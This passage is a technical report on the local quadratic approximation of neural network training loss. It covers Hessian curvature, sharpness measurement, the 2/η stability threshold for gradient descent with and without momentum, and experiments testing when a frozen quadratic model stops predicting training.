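# The local quadratic model of neural network training loss and its limits for predicting stability

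## The quadratic approximation of a training loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer on one example, and the training loss L(w) is its average over all the examples, where w is the list of weights. The two loss functions used repeatedly in this report are the squared loss, which is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, and the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

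The gradient g(w) is the vector of first derivatives of L, one per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t))

The factor η is the step size, also called the learning rate. In full-batch gradient descent, every training example contributes to the gradient at every step. Practitioners nearly always use a small random sample of examples (a minibatch) instead, but the theory starts with the full-batch version because it has no randomness.

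The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but whether a step of a given size is safe also depends on how quickly that slope changes, which the second derivatives measure. The local quadratic model replaces the loss near a chosen set of weights with the simplest function that has both slope and curvature. Much of the theory of step sizes relies on this model because gradient descent on a quadratic function can be solved exactly.

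### The expansion and its curvatures

Take some weights w, the expansion point, and a displacement d away from them. The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss is

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

The term gᵀd is the slope along d times the distance. H is the Hessian, the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to weights i and j. For a smooth loss, the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so H is symmetric and therefore has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. H only scales an eigenvector q, so Hq = λq, where the number λ is the eigenvalue of q.

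Eigenvalues are curvatures. Along any direction v of length one, the second derivative of the loss is vᵀHv, and along an eigenvector this is just λ. If cᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector and gᵢ the slope in that direction, the model becomes

L(w) + Σᵢ (gᵢcᵢ + ½ λᵢcᵢ²)

which is a sum of separate parabolas, one per direction, with no interaction between them. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward like the floor of a valley, a negative one means it curves downward like the top of a ridge, and an eigenvalue near zero means the slope hardly changes.

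The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and its direction is the top eigenvector. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses "sharpness" only in this sense. Older papers use the word for several other quantities, often in arguments about how well a network does on new data.

A toy network with two weights, a and b, illustrates all of this. Its output is ab, its target is 1, and its squared loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 0.5, the loss is 0.281, and the Hessian has diagonal entries of 0.25 and off-diagonal entries of −0.5. Its eigenvalues are 0.75, in the direction where one weight rises as the other falls, and −0.25, in the direction where both rise together. The sharpness is therefore 0.75. A gradient descent step from this point raises both weights equally, so it moves exactly along the direction of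 negative curvature.

### How far the approximation reaches

The expansion leaves out every term of third order and above. How much that costs depends on the size of the third derivative. Suppose it is at most ρ in every direction, which, as Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming Curvature*, is the same as supposing that the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Two bounds follow:

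error in the gradient ≤ ρ‖d‖²/2

error in the loss ≤ ρ‖d‖³/6

where ‖d‖ is the length of the displacement. The proof in *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) takes a few lines. Travel in a straight line from w to w + d. A fraction t of the way along, the Hessian has changed by at most tρ‖d‖, so the true gradient is drifting away from the model's gradient, g + Hd, at a rate of at most tρ‖d‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one half. The loss error accumulates from the gradient error along the same line, and a second integration turns the half into a sixth.

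The quadratic model is local in the sense that halving the displacement cuts the bound on the loss error by a factor of eight and the bound on the gradient error by a factor of four. The loss bound also gives a rough radius within which the model can be trusted. In a direction with curvature λ, the bound equals the curvature term ½λ‖d‖² when the displacement reaches 3λ/ρ. For gradient descent, the gradient bound is more relevant because the update never uses the value of the loss.

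These statements are conditional, and no single useful value of ρ holds over a network's whole weight space. Even in the toy network, the third derivatives grow without limit as the weights do. But the proof only needs the bound to hold within some ball around w, so it still applies to displacements inside that ball. Moving the toy weights from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a true loss of 0.2048, close to the modelled 0.2038. Moving them from 0.5 to 1, where the network fits its target perfectly, gives a true loss of 0 but a modelled loss of −0.156, which is impossible for a squared loss.

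Along a direction of negative curvature, the quadratic model decreases without bound, but real training losses cannot go below zero, so the model must eventually become inaccurate. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol, 2019) compared the model with the true loss along individual directions and found a close match where curvature was positive and a poor one where it was negative. For positive eigenvalues, the best step along the eigenvector was roughly one over the eigenvalue, as it would be on an exact parabola, but the corresponding relation did not hold for negative eigenvalues.

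### Rebuilt and frozen models

Two different procedures are called "the quadratic approximation", and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives both in full.

One rebuilds the model at every step. The expansion point is always the current weights, and the only displacement that matters is the next update, d = −ηg. Substituting this into the expansion gives

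L(w − ηg) ≈ L(w) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

For a gradient descent step of size η, the quadratic model predicts a loss of L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian at θ. The middle term is the decrease predicted from the slope alone, and the last term corrects it for curvature. Since gᵀHg is at most the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of H) times ‖g‖², the predicted loss falls whenever η is below 2 divided by the sharpness. The model only has to be accurate for one step, because the next step uses a new model built from the gradient and Hessian at the new point.

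The other procedure fixes the quadratic model at one expansion point w₀ and runs the optimizer on it for many steps. Every gradient comes from the formula g₀ + H₀(w − w₀), with g₀ and H₀ fixed, and the error bounds depend on the total displacement from w₀. An intermediate method, described in *Second-order optimization with lazy Hessians* (2022), reuses an old Hessian as the weights change.

The difference matters for stability because divergence happens over many steps. Strictly speaking, only a frozen model can predict divergence; a rebuilt model predicts whether the next step lowers the loss. The rebuilt model can be accurate at each of a thousand consecutive steps even if a model frozen at the first of them is useless by the fiftieth. When a paper reports that the quadratic approximation works or fails, it helps to check which procedure it tested and over how many steps.

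### The two parts of the Hessian

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's output, so the chain rule splits the Hessian in two. Write z for the output on one example, J for the matrix of first derivatives of z with respect to the weights (the Jacobian), and ℓ for the loss function. Then the Hessian for that example is

H = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

and the full Hessian is the average over examples. The term Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the curvature of the loss function but only first derivatives of the network. The remaining term contains the curvature of the network itself, weighted by how much the loss would change if the output changed. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, call it the nonlinear modeling error matrix.

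Only the remaining term can produce negative eigenvalues. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both convex in the output, so ∇²ℓ has no negative eigenvalues. For squared loss, ∇²ℓ is the identity, and for a two-class logistic loss it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. The curvature of the Gauss-Newton matrix along a direction v is (Jv)ᵀ(∇²ℓ)(Jv), which is therefore never negative. The curvature of the remaining term can be negative because ∂ℓ/∂zₖ and ∇²zₖ can each take either sign.

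However, this term shrinks as the network learns, and it vanishes at weights that fit every example exactly, because ∂ℓ/∂zₖ is zero there. For squared loss, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the gap between the two matrices by the sum of the absolute prediction errors times a bound on the second derivatives of the individual errors.

In the toy network at a = b = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton matrix has curvature 0.5 in the direction where both weights rise and 0 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. The prediction error is −0.75, so the remaining term of the Hessian adds −0.75 in the first direction and +0.75 in the second, giving the eigenvalues −0.25 and 0.75 found above. The two matrices therefore have different top eigenvectors. At a = b = 1 the error is zero and the two matrices are equal, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.

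The Gauss-Newton approximation is usually better than this in real networks. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with logistic and cross-entropy losses and found that the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue was an excellent approximation to the sharpness. Cai and colleagues measured the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rescaled to suit their adaptive optimizer, throughout pretraining in language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. After the initial learning-rate ramp-up, the most negative eigenvalue was at most about a tenth of the size of the largest positive one. The Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore a good substitute for the Hessian when estimating sharpness, but a poor one for questions that depend on whether any curvature is negative.

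ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, and software sets it to zero there too. The loss of a ReLU network is therefore not smooth enough for the error bounds to apply, and a computed Hessian misses any curvature from the kinks. Dauphin and colleagues point out that the diagonal of the remaining term is zero in practice for such networks, but not for networks with smooth activations such as GELU.

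### Three approximations that are easy to confuse

A Taylor expansion can go in at different places, and the results behave differently.

Expanding the loss to second order in the parameters gives the quadratic model, which has constant curvature. Expanding only the network's output, to first order, and keeping the loss function unchanged gives the linearized network with its true loss. With squared loss, this second model is also quadratic, and its curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix. With cross-entropy, its curvature varies because ∇²ℓ changes with the predicted probabilities, even though the Jacobian stays fixed. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, compare the two kinds of model on a language model. Their version with the true loss is a logistic regression. Their quadratic version is a second-order expansion of that regression problem, so it uses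 the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. They use this matrix to keep the objective from falling without limit along directions of negative curvature.

The remaining option is to expand the network's output to second order in the weights and put the result into the loss function. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) and *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington, 2022) study networks of this kind. The output is quadratic in the weights, so the squared loss is quartic (degree four). Dropping the second-order part of the output recovers the linearized network. With that part included, the Jacobian changes with the weights, and the sharpness can rise or fall during training, whereas on a quadratic loss it is constant. The term "quadratic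 model" is ambiguous, since it refers to a model with this quartic loss in the title of Zhu and colleagues but to a quadratic loss in the title of Meterez and colleagues.

The toy network, expanded at a = b = 0.5 and evaluated at a = b = 1, separates the three:

| Approximation | Squared loss as a function of the weights | Predicted loss (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to second order, with the Hessian | Quadratic, possibly with negative curvature | −0.156 |
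| Output to first order, true loss function | Quadratic, never with negative curvature | 0.031 |
| Output to second order, true loss function | Quartic | 0 |

The last row is exact only because the toy output ab happens to be quadratic already.

### Measuring sharpness

A network with 23 million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, or some two petabytes at four bytes each. Nobody forms it. What makes measurement possible is that the product of the Hessian with a chosen vector v is cheap:

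Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

Differentiating the inner product of the gradient with a fixed vector v gives the exact Hessian-vector product. This takes roughly as much compute as two backward passes through the network and about as much memory as a gradient. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about five seconds per product for a 23-million-weight image network on 128 images, using a laptop-class processor with no graphics card.

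Power iteration uses such products to estimate the dominant eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector y, then repeatedly replaces y with Hy and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the part of y along eigenvector i by λᵢ, so the part along the dominant eigenvector grows relative to the rest, and yᵀHy approaches the dominant eigenvalue. Convergence is slow when the two largest eigenvalues are close together, and also because a random start in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the dominant eigenvector. Ramasinghe and colleagues instead start from the eigenvector found at the previous training step, which has usually moved very little. This lets them track curvature in billion-weight language models with fewer than five products per step.

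Power iteration finds the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, which is the sharpness as long as the negative eigenvalues are comparatively small in magnitude. To find the most negative eigenvalue, *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) first subtracts an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue from every eigenvalue, which makes the most negative one the largest in magnitude.

The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products as power iteration but keeps the span of all the vectors v, Hv, H²v and so on, instead of only the latest vector. It builds an orthogonal basis for that span and finds the eigenvalues of the small matrix that represents H restricted to it. In exact arithmetic, its estimate of the sharpness is at least as good as that of power iteration from the same start with the same number of products. According to *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow* (2019), Lanczos typically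 needs orders of magnitude fewer iterations than there are weights.

The choice of data causes more trouble than the choice of algorithm. Sharpness is a property of the full training loss, so each Hessian-vector product should run over the whole dataset. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, did this by spreading the data over many machines and summing the results in double precision, which took about three days for one large image network. Cohen and colleagues used only the first 5,000 of 50,000 images in their largest image experiments. Using a single minibatch takes even less computation, but the result is biased. Cai and colleagues point out that the smallest eigenvalue of a minibatch Hessian is, on average, at or below that of the full Hessian, and sometimes far below it. The same argument implies that a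 minibatch tends to overestimate the largest eigenvalue. Cai and colleagues therefore draw a fresh batch at each round of power iteration.

LeCun and colleagues used the quadratic model to reason about step sizes in papers from 1993 and 1998. Cohen and colleagues cite these papers as the source of the conventional advice that the step size should never exceed 2 divided by the current sharpness.

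## What gradient descent does on a quadratic

The advice to keep the step size below 2 divided by the sharpness comes from a short calculation on a fixed quadratic model. Gradient descent on this model separates into one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, and each can be solved exactly.

### One multiplier per eigenvector

Suppose that no eigenvalue of H is zero. The quadratic then has exactly one stationary point w*, where its gradient vanishes, and the gradient at any other w is H(w − w*). Substituting this into the gradient descent update gives

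w(t+1) − w* = (I − ηH)(w(t) − w*)

where I is the identity matrix. Call w − w* the error, and let xᵢ be its component along the i-th eigenvector. H multiplies that component by λᵢ and doesn't mix it with the others, so

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − ηλᵢ) xᵢ(t)

After t steps the component is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ times its starting value. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, builds a whole account of gradient descent and momentum on this formula. The size and sign of the multiplier 1 − ηλ settle what happens along each eigenvector:

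| ηλ | Multiplier | Error along the eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Above 1 | Grows without changing sign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks smoothly |
| Exactly 1 | 0 | Vanishes in one step |
| Between 1 and 2 | Between −1 and 0 | Changes sign at every step and shrinks |
| Exactly 2 | −1 | Changes sign at every step and keeps its size |
| Above 2 | Below −1 | Changes sign at every step and grows |

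The sign changes come from overshooting. At distance x from the bottom of a parabola with curvature λ, the slope is λx and the step has length ηλx. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the step crosses the bottom and lands closer to it on the other side. If ηλ is above 2, the step lands farther from the bottom than it started, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer.

Gradient descent therefore converges from every starting point only if 0 < ηλ < 2 for every eigenvalue. If any positive eigenvalue violates this condition, the largest one does, so the sharpness is the number to compare with the stability threshold, 2/η. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the slope along its eigenvector never changes, so the weights move by the same amount along that direction at every step, or stay put if the slope is zero.

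On a quadratic the multipliers are constant, but on other losses they can change during training, so a single run can pass through several of these cases. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) gives the example L(x, y) = e⁻ˣy², for which each step multiplies y by exactly 1 − 2ηe⁻ˣ. Gradient descent on this loss never lowers x. If x starts low enough, y first oscillates with growing size, and as x rises, the oscillations shrink and then give way to smooth decay.

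### An example with eigenvalues 20 and 1

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a two-dimensional quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. The sharp direction is stable for step sizes below 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 along the sharp direction and 0.91 along the flat one. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89. Starting with an error of 1 in both directions, and measuring the loss from the bottom of the bowl, gives:

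| Step | Sharp, η = 0.09 | Flat, η = 0.09 | Loss, η = 0.09 | Sharp, η = 0.11 | Flat, η = 0.11 | Loss, η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.91 | 6.81 | −1.20 | 0.89 | 14.8 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.62 | 1.27 | −2.49 | 0.56 | 62.1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 6.19 | 0.31 | 383 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.013 | 38.3 | 0.097 | 14,698 |

The run at 0.11 diverges only along the sharp direction. Along the flat direction, it makes faster progress than the run at 0.09, and would continue to do so however large the sharp component became, because the two components evolve independently on a quadratic.

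Small step sizes are unattractive because the slowest direction sets the overall rate, and in the stable run that is soon the flat direction. Goh shows that the best step size is η = 2/(λmax + λmin), which makes the multipliers of the largest and smallest eigenvalues equal in size. In this example it is 2/21, or about 0.095, and both errors shrink by a factor of 0.905 per step. This step size is 95% of the largest stable one. With eigenvalues of 1,000 and 1, it would be 99.9%. On a badly conditioned quadratic, whose eigenvalues differ greatly in size, the fastest training uses a step size just below the stability threshold.

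### Slow growth just above the threshold

Just above the threshold, the oscillation grows gradually. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η by y, the multiplier is −(1 + ηy). *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) uses this form to analyze training near the threshold. When ηy is small, the oscillation doubles in amplitude about every 0.69/(ηy) steps.

At ηλ = 2.02, 1% above the threshold, the multiplier is −1.02, so the oscillation doubles in size about every 35 steps and grows a thousandfold in about 350. At 0.1% above the threshold, doubling takes about 350 steps, and at 10% above, as in the example, it takes fewer than four.

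A real network may spend a long time in a region where the quadratic model is unstable before the instability is visible in its loss. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier at η = 0.01, for which the sharpness threshold is 200. After the sharpness reached 200, the weights oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, but the loss at first kept falling and spiked only about 215 steps later. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) shows the same order of events in a Vision Transformer, an image network built from the attention layers used in language models.

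### Growth under negative curvature

If λ is negative, the multiplier is 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 at every positive step size, so the weights move steadily away from the stationary point and stay on the same side of it. This counts as divergence, as does the growth that occurs when λ exceeds 2/η, but the two affect the loss differently. Along an eigenvector, the loss relative to the stationary point is ½λx², which increases as the weights diverge if λ is above 2/η and decreases if λ is negative. In the negative case, gradient descent is reducing the loss as intended, but the quadratic has no minimum for it to converge to.

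The toy network from the previous section, with output ab and target 1, is an example. Its quadratic model, frozen at a = b = 0.5, has curvature −0.25 in the direction that raises both weights. The model's stationary point is at a = b = −1, and at η = 0.4 the multiplier is 1.1. After ten steps on the frozen model, both weights have reached 2.89 and the modelled loss is −2.9. Gradient descent on the true loss takes the same first step, to 0.65, but then slows down, and by step five both weights are at 0.994, close to the perfect fit at 1.

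Reducing the step size cures growth above 2/η but not growth under negative curvature. Halving η roughly halves the growth per step, but gradient descent then needs twice as many steps to cover the same ground, and the total growth hardly changes. The eigenvalue needn't be large either. At λ = −0.02/η the multiplier is 1.02, so the error doubles every 35 steps, just as fast as when the sharpness exceeds the threshold by 1%. (Measurements of negative curvature in language models come later.)

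Weight decay can remove this kind of growth if the curvature is only slightly negative. It subtracts an extra ηγw from the weights at each step, where γ is its strength, and this adds γ to every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue between −γ and 0 then behaves like a small positive one. Weight decay also lowers the stability threshold slightly, to 2/η − γ. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for plain gradient descent.

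Growth under negative curvature also helps gradient descent escape strict saddles, which are stationary points where at least one Hessian eigenvalue is negative. On a quadratic, gradient descent can only settle at a strict saddle if it starts with zero error along every growing direction. For general losses, the lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) cite a theorem that, under suitable regularity conditions and with small enough constant steps, gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddles with probability one. The theorem doesn't limit how long the escape takes. On a quadratic, for example, an error of one millionth takes about 700 steps to reach 1 if each step multiplies it by 1.02.

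### When a step raises the loss

The multipliers also give the exact change in the loss from one step. Along one eigenvector, the loss goes from ½λx² to ½λ(1 − ηλ)²x². Since the slope there is λx, the difference is −η times the squared slope plus ½η²λ times the squared slope. Adding up all the eigenvectors gives

L(w − ηg) − L(w) = −η‖g‖² + (η²/2) gᵀHg

This is the prediction of the rebuilt model from the previous section, and on a quadratic it holds exactly. The loss rises if and only if

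gᵀHg / ‖g‖² > 2/η

The left-hand side is the curvature along the gradient, which Kalra and colleagues call directional sharpness. It is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared slope along its eigenvector. It cannot exceed the sharpness, and equals it only when the gradient lies along the top eigenvector (or a combination of eigenvectors that share the top eigenvalue).

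The loss can therefore fall on the next step even when the sharpness is above 2/η. Take the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1 again, at η = 0.11, with a starting error of 0.01 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one. The sharpness of 20 exceeds the threshold of 18.2, but the curvature along the gradient is only 1.7 because nearly all of the slope is in the flat direction. The loss falls for ten steps, from 0.501 to 0.087, while the error along the sharp direction grows from 0.01 to 0.062. By then the sharp component dominates the gradient, and the eleventh step raises the loss to 0.094. At step 20 the loss is 1.47.

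Kalra and colleagues observed a matching pattern in a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. With full batches, the sharpness climbed gradually to 2/η, while the curvature along the gradient stayed almost constant early in training and then jumped to the same value. We would expect such a jump from the quadratic model. While the sharpness is below the threshold, gradient descent keeps damping the component along the top eigenvector, so the gradient contains little of it. Once the sharpness passes the threshold, that component grows until it makes up most of the gradient.

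A version of the one-step formula holds exactly for any loss with continuous second derivatives. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, Litman (2026) replaces gᵀHg with r‖g‖², where r is a weighted average of the curvature in the step direction along the straight line from w to w − ηg. The weight is greatest at the start of the line and falls steadily to zero at the end. A step lowers the loss exactly when r is below 2/η.

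Because this is an identity, it limits what measuring r can show. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tracks a closely related quantity, directional smoothness, and notes that it rises to 2/η "almost by definition" once the loss falls for a while and then starts to oscillate. The same argument does not apply to the sharpness, which could in principle be far above the curvature along the step, so finding that the sharpness stays near 2/η is more informative.

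### The descent lemma

The descent lemma turns the one-step formula into a guarantee. Suppose that the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere on the line from w to w − ηg. Then Litman's average r is at most ℓ too, and

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖g‖²

If η is below 2/ℓ and the gradient is not zero, the loss must fall. The guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/ℓ, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2ℓ). Damian and colleagues describe 1/ℓ as a popular criterion for choosing the step size.

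Textbook proofs of the lemma don't use the exact formula. The proof in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* bounds how fast the gradient can change and integrates along the step, much like the proof of the error bounds in the previous section.

Statements of the lemma differ in how much of the weight space the sharpness bound must cover. Damian and colleagues assume a bound at all weights, while Tarmoun and colleagues require one only on a convex set that contains both the old and the new weights. The line segment between the old and new weights is such a set, and the exact formula shows that the bound needs to hold only there. The textbook version limits how fast the gradient changes, which also limits the size of negative eigenvalues, but the conclusion doesn't need that second limit.

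You cannot replace ℓ in any version with the sharpness at the current weights alone. In the toy network at a = b = 0.5, the sharpness is 0.75, so a step size of 2.6 satisfies η < 2/0.75 ≈ 2.67. The step takes both weights to 1.475, and the loss rises from 0.281 to 0.691. The sharpness at the new weights is 5.5, and the average r along the step is 1.2, well above the limit of 2/η ≈ 0.77. A step size that satisfies the inequality cannot raise the loss on a quadratic, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

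The lemma can thus fail to apply in two ways. If the sharpness is below 2/η at the start of a step but exceeds it further along, the loss may rise. If the sharpness is above 2/η but the gradient has only a small component along the top eigenvector, the loss may well fall, as it did for ten steps in the example above.

### Thresholds with momentum

Polyak momentum, also known as the heavy-ball method, adds to each update a fraction β of the previous one, with β between 0 and 1:

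w(t+1) = w(t) − ηg(w(t)) + β(w(t) − w(t−1))

On a quadratic the eigenvectors still evolve separately, but each new error now depends on the last two:

x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ) x(t) − β x(t−1)

To solve this, try x(t) = σᵗ, which works if

σ² − (1 + β − ηλ)σ + β = 0

The two roots σ replace the factor 1 − ηλ, and the method is stable when both have absolute value below 1. Their product is β, so if they are complex, both have absolute value √β, which is below 1. Instability can therefore begin only when a real root reaches 1 or −1. Setting σ = 1 gives ηλ = 0, and setting σ = −1 gives ηλ = 2 + 2β. The stable range is 0 < ηλ < 2 + 2β, and the stability threshold is (2 + 2β)/η. The lower end of the range is still 0, so negative curvature still produces growth at every step size.

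For the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, momentum of β = 0.9 raises the largest stable step size from 0.1 to 0.19, so the run at 0.11, which diverged without momentum, now converges. It converges slowly, with both errors multiplied by about 0.95 per step on average, because 0.9 is too much momentum for such a mild difference in curvature. Goh's formulas for the best settings give η = 0.134 and β = 0.40, with a long-run factor of 0.63, compared with 0.905 for the best plain gradient descent. Momentum can also make the loss rise for a while before it falls again, even at a stable step size, so stability no longer implies that every step lowers the loss.

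Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at a look-ahead point, w(t) + β(w(t) − w(t−1)), instead of at w(t). The recurrence becomes

x(t+1) = (1 + β)(1 − ηλ) x(t) − β(1 − ηλ) x(t−1)

For Nesterov momentum, setting σ = −1 in the corresponding equation gives a curvature threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). This is lower than 2/η for any positive β, so Nesterov momentum becomes unstable at a lower curvature than plain gradient descent with the same step size.

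The formulas also depend on how the software defines momentum. Some implementations keep a running average of gradients, in which the newest gradient has weight 1 − β instead of 1. This has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1 − β, and the Polyak threshold becomes (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β), the form in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026). At β = 0.9 the two conventions differ by a factor of ten:

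| Method | Stability threshold | Threshold at β = 0.9 | Largest stable η for λ = 20, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η | 0.10 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η | 0.19 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 1.36/η | 0.068 |
| Polyak momentum, running average | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 38/η | 1.9 |

All four thresholds assume full-batch gradients. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that curvature also levels off near the Polyak and Nesterov thresholds when batches are large, but that momentum lowers the level to about 2(1 − β)/η when batches are small.

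## Replacing the real loss with its quadratic model during training

The thresholds in the previous section are exact for a quadratic loss, but a neural network's loss isn't quadratic. One can test how much this matters by interrupting a training run, replacing the loss with its quadratic model at the current weights, and continuing gradient descent on that fixed model with the same step size. Cohen and colleagues ran this test in an appendix to their 2021 paper.

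### The switch experiment

Their network was small, with about 657,000 weights. It had two hidden layers of 200 units each, with tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) as the activation, and ten outputs, one per image class. The training set was the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10. They trained the network once with cross-entropy and once with squared loss, using targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others in the squared-loss run. In each run they chose six steps at which to switch from the real loss to the frozen model, three before the sharpness reached 2/η and three after.

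| Loss function | Step size | Threshold 2/η | Switches before the threshold | Switches after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2/60 | 60 | Steps 200, 400, 600 | Steps 800, 1,000, 1,200 |
| Squared loss | 2/200 | 200 | Steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 | Steps 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 |

After the three early switches, the loss on the frozen quadratic model nearly matched the real training loss. After the three late switches, the quadratic model's loss quickly blew up, while the real loss kept falling, though not at every step. This happened with both loss functions.

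Part of it was certain in advance. If the sharpness is above 2/η at the switch, gradient descent on the frozen model has to diverge eventually. What the experiment added was the speed, since the loss could have gone on falling for many steps first, as it did in the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. Two things probably made the divergence fast. By the time of the late switches the real weights were already oscillating along the sharp directions, so the frozen model started with a sizeable error there. Several directions were also unstable at once. When Cohen and colleagues tracked the six largest eigenvalues of the same network under squared loss, all six rose past 2/η and levelled off just above it. (Under cross-entropy, some of the six levelled off below.)

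The agreement before the threshold is the more informative half of the experiment because it was not guaranteed. However, the experiment used only one architecture and compared loss curves rather than weights, and two different paths through weight space can have similar losses.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the quadratic model is a good description of local progress before the threshold and an extremely poor one after it. They leave open whether a simple change, such as ignoring one direction, would fix the model. Their result applies to quadratic models that are kept fixed, not ones rebuilt at every step.

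### Why the frozen model is accurate at first

The error bounds from the first section explain the agreement once we follow how errors build up. Let e(t) be the difference between the real weights and the weights on the frozen model, t steps after the switch. Subtracting one update from the other gives

e(t+1) = (I − ηH₀) e(t) − η r(t)

where H₀ is the frozen Hessian and r(t) is the error in the model's gradient at the real weights. If the real weights have moved a distance ‖d(t)‖ since the switch, r(t) is at most ρ‖d(t)‖²/2, where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Each step therefore adds a small new error and multiplies the old one by the familiar factors 1 − ηλ.

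When every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2/η, none of these factors exceeds 1 in size, so old errors never grow. Suppose the gradient keeps a length of at most G. After t steps the weights have moved at most ηGt, and adding up the new errors over T steps gives a total of about

ρG²(ηT)³/6

The frozen model stays accurate for a while if the gradient is small or the curvature changes slowly, and halving the number of steps cuts the bound on its error by a factor of eight. It is more accurate still along a direction with high curvature λ, where a steady gradient error r shifts the weights by only r/λ because the curvature pulls them back.

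Above the threshold, the approximation becomes unreliable because gradient descent on the frozen model moves the weights far from the expansion point. At ηλ = 2.1, an oscillation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, or about 117 over 50 steps. The bound on the gradient error is proportional to the square of the displacement, so it grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 over the same period.

Negative eigenvalues also have factors above 1, so errors along their eigenvectors grow even before the threshold. The overlap of the loss curves suggests that this growth was too slow to notice over the stretch tested. It is harder to say how long the overlap should last, because Cohen and colleagues did not measure ρ.

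A quadratic model frozen early in training cannot predict when instability begins. In the cross-entropy run, the real sharpness reached 60 between steps 600 and 800. A model frozen at step 600 has a fixed sharpness below 60, so it never becomes unstable along its top eigenvector. Predicting the onset of instability requires repeatedly rebuilding the model as the sharpness rises.

### How instability begins

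When rebuilt this way, the quadratic model describes the onset well. The previous section's run at η = 0.01 used this same network, and its loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness reached 200. To follow the growing oscillation, Cohen and colleagues computed the top eigenvector when the sharpness crossed 200 and recorded the position of the weights along this fixed direction.

The quadratic model gives two reasons for the delay. One is that the growth starts from nothing. At the moment of crossing, the multiplier along the top eigenvector is exactly −1, which keeps an oscillation at constant size. If the sharpness then rises by α per step, the multiplier s steps later is −(1 + ηαs), and multiplying these together gives a total growth over t steps of about

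exp(ηαt²/2)

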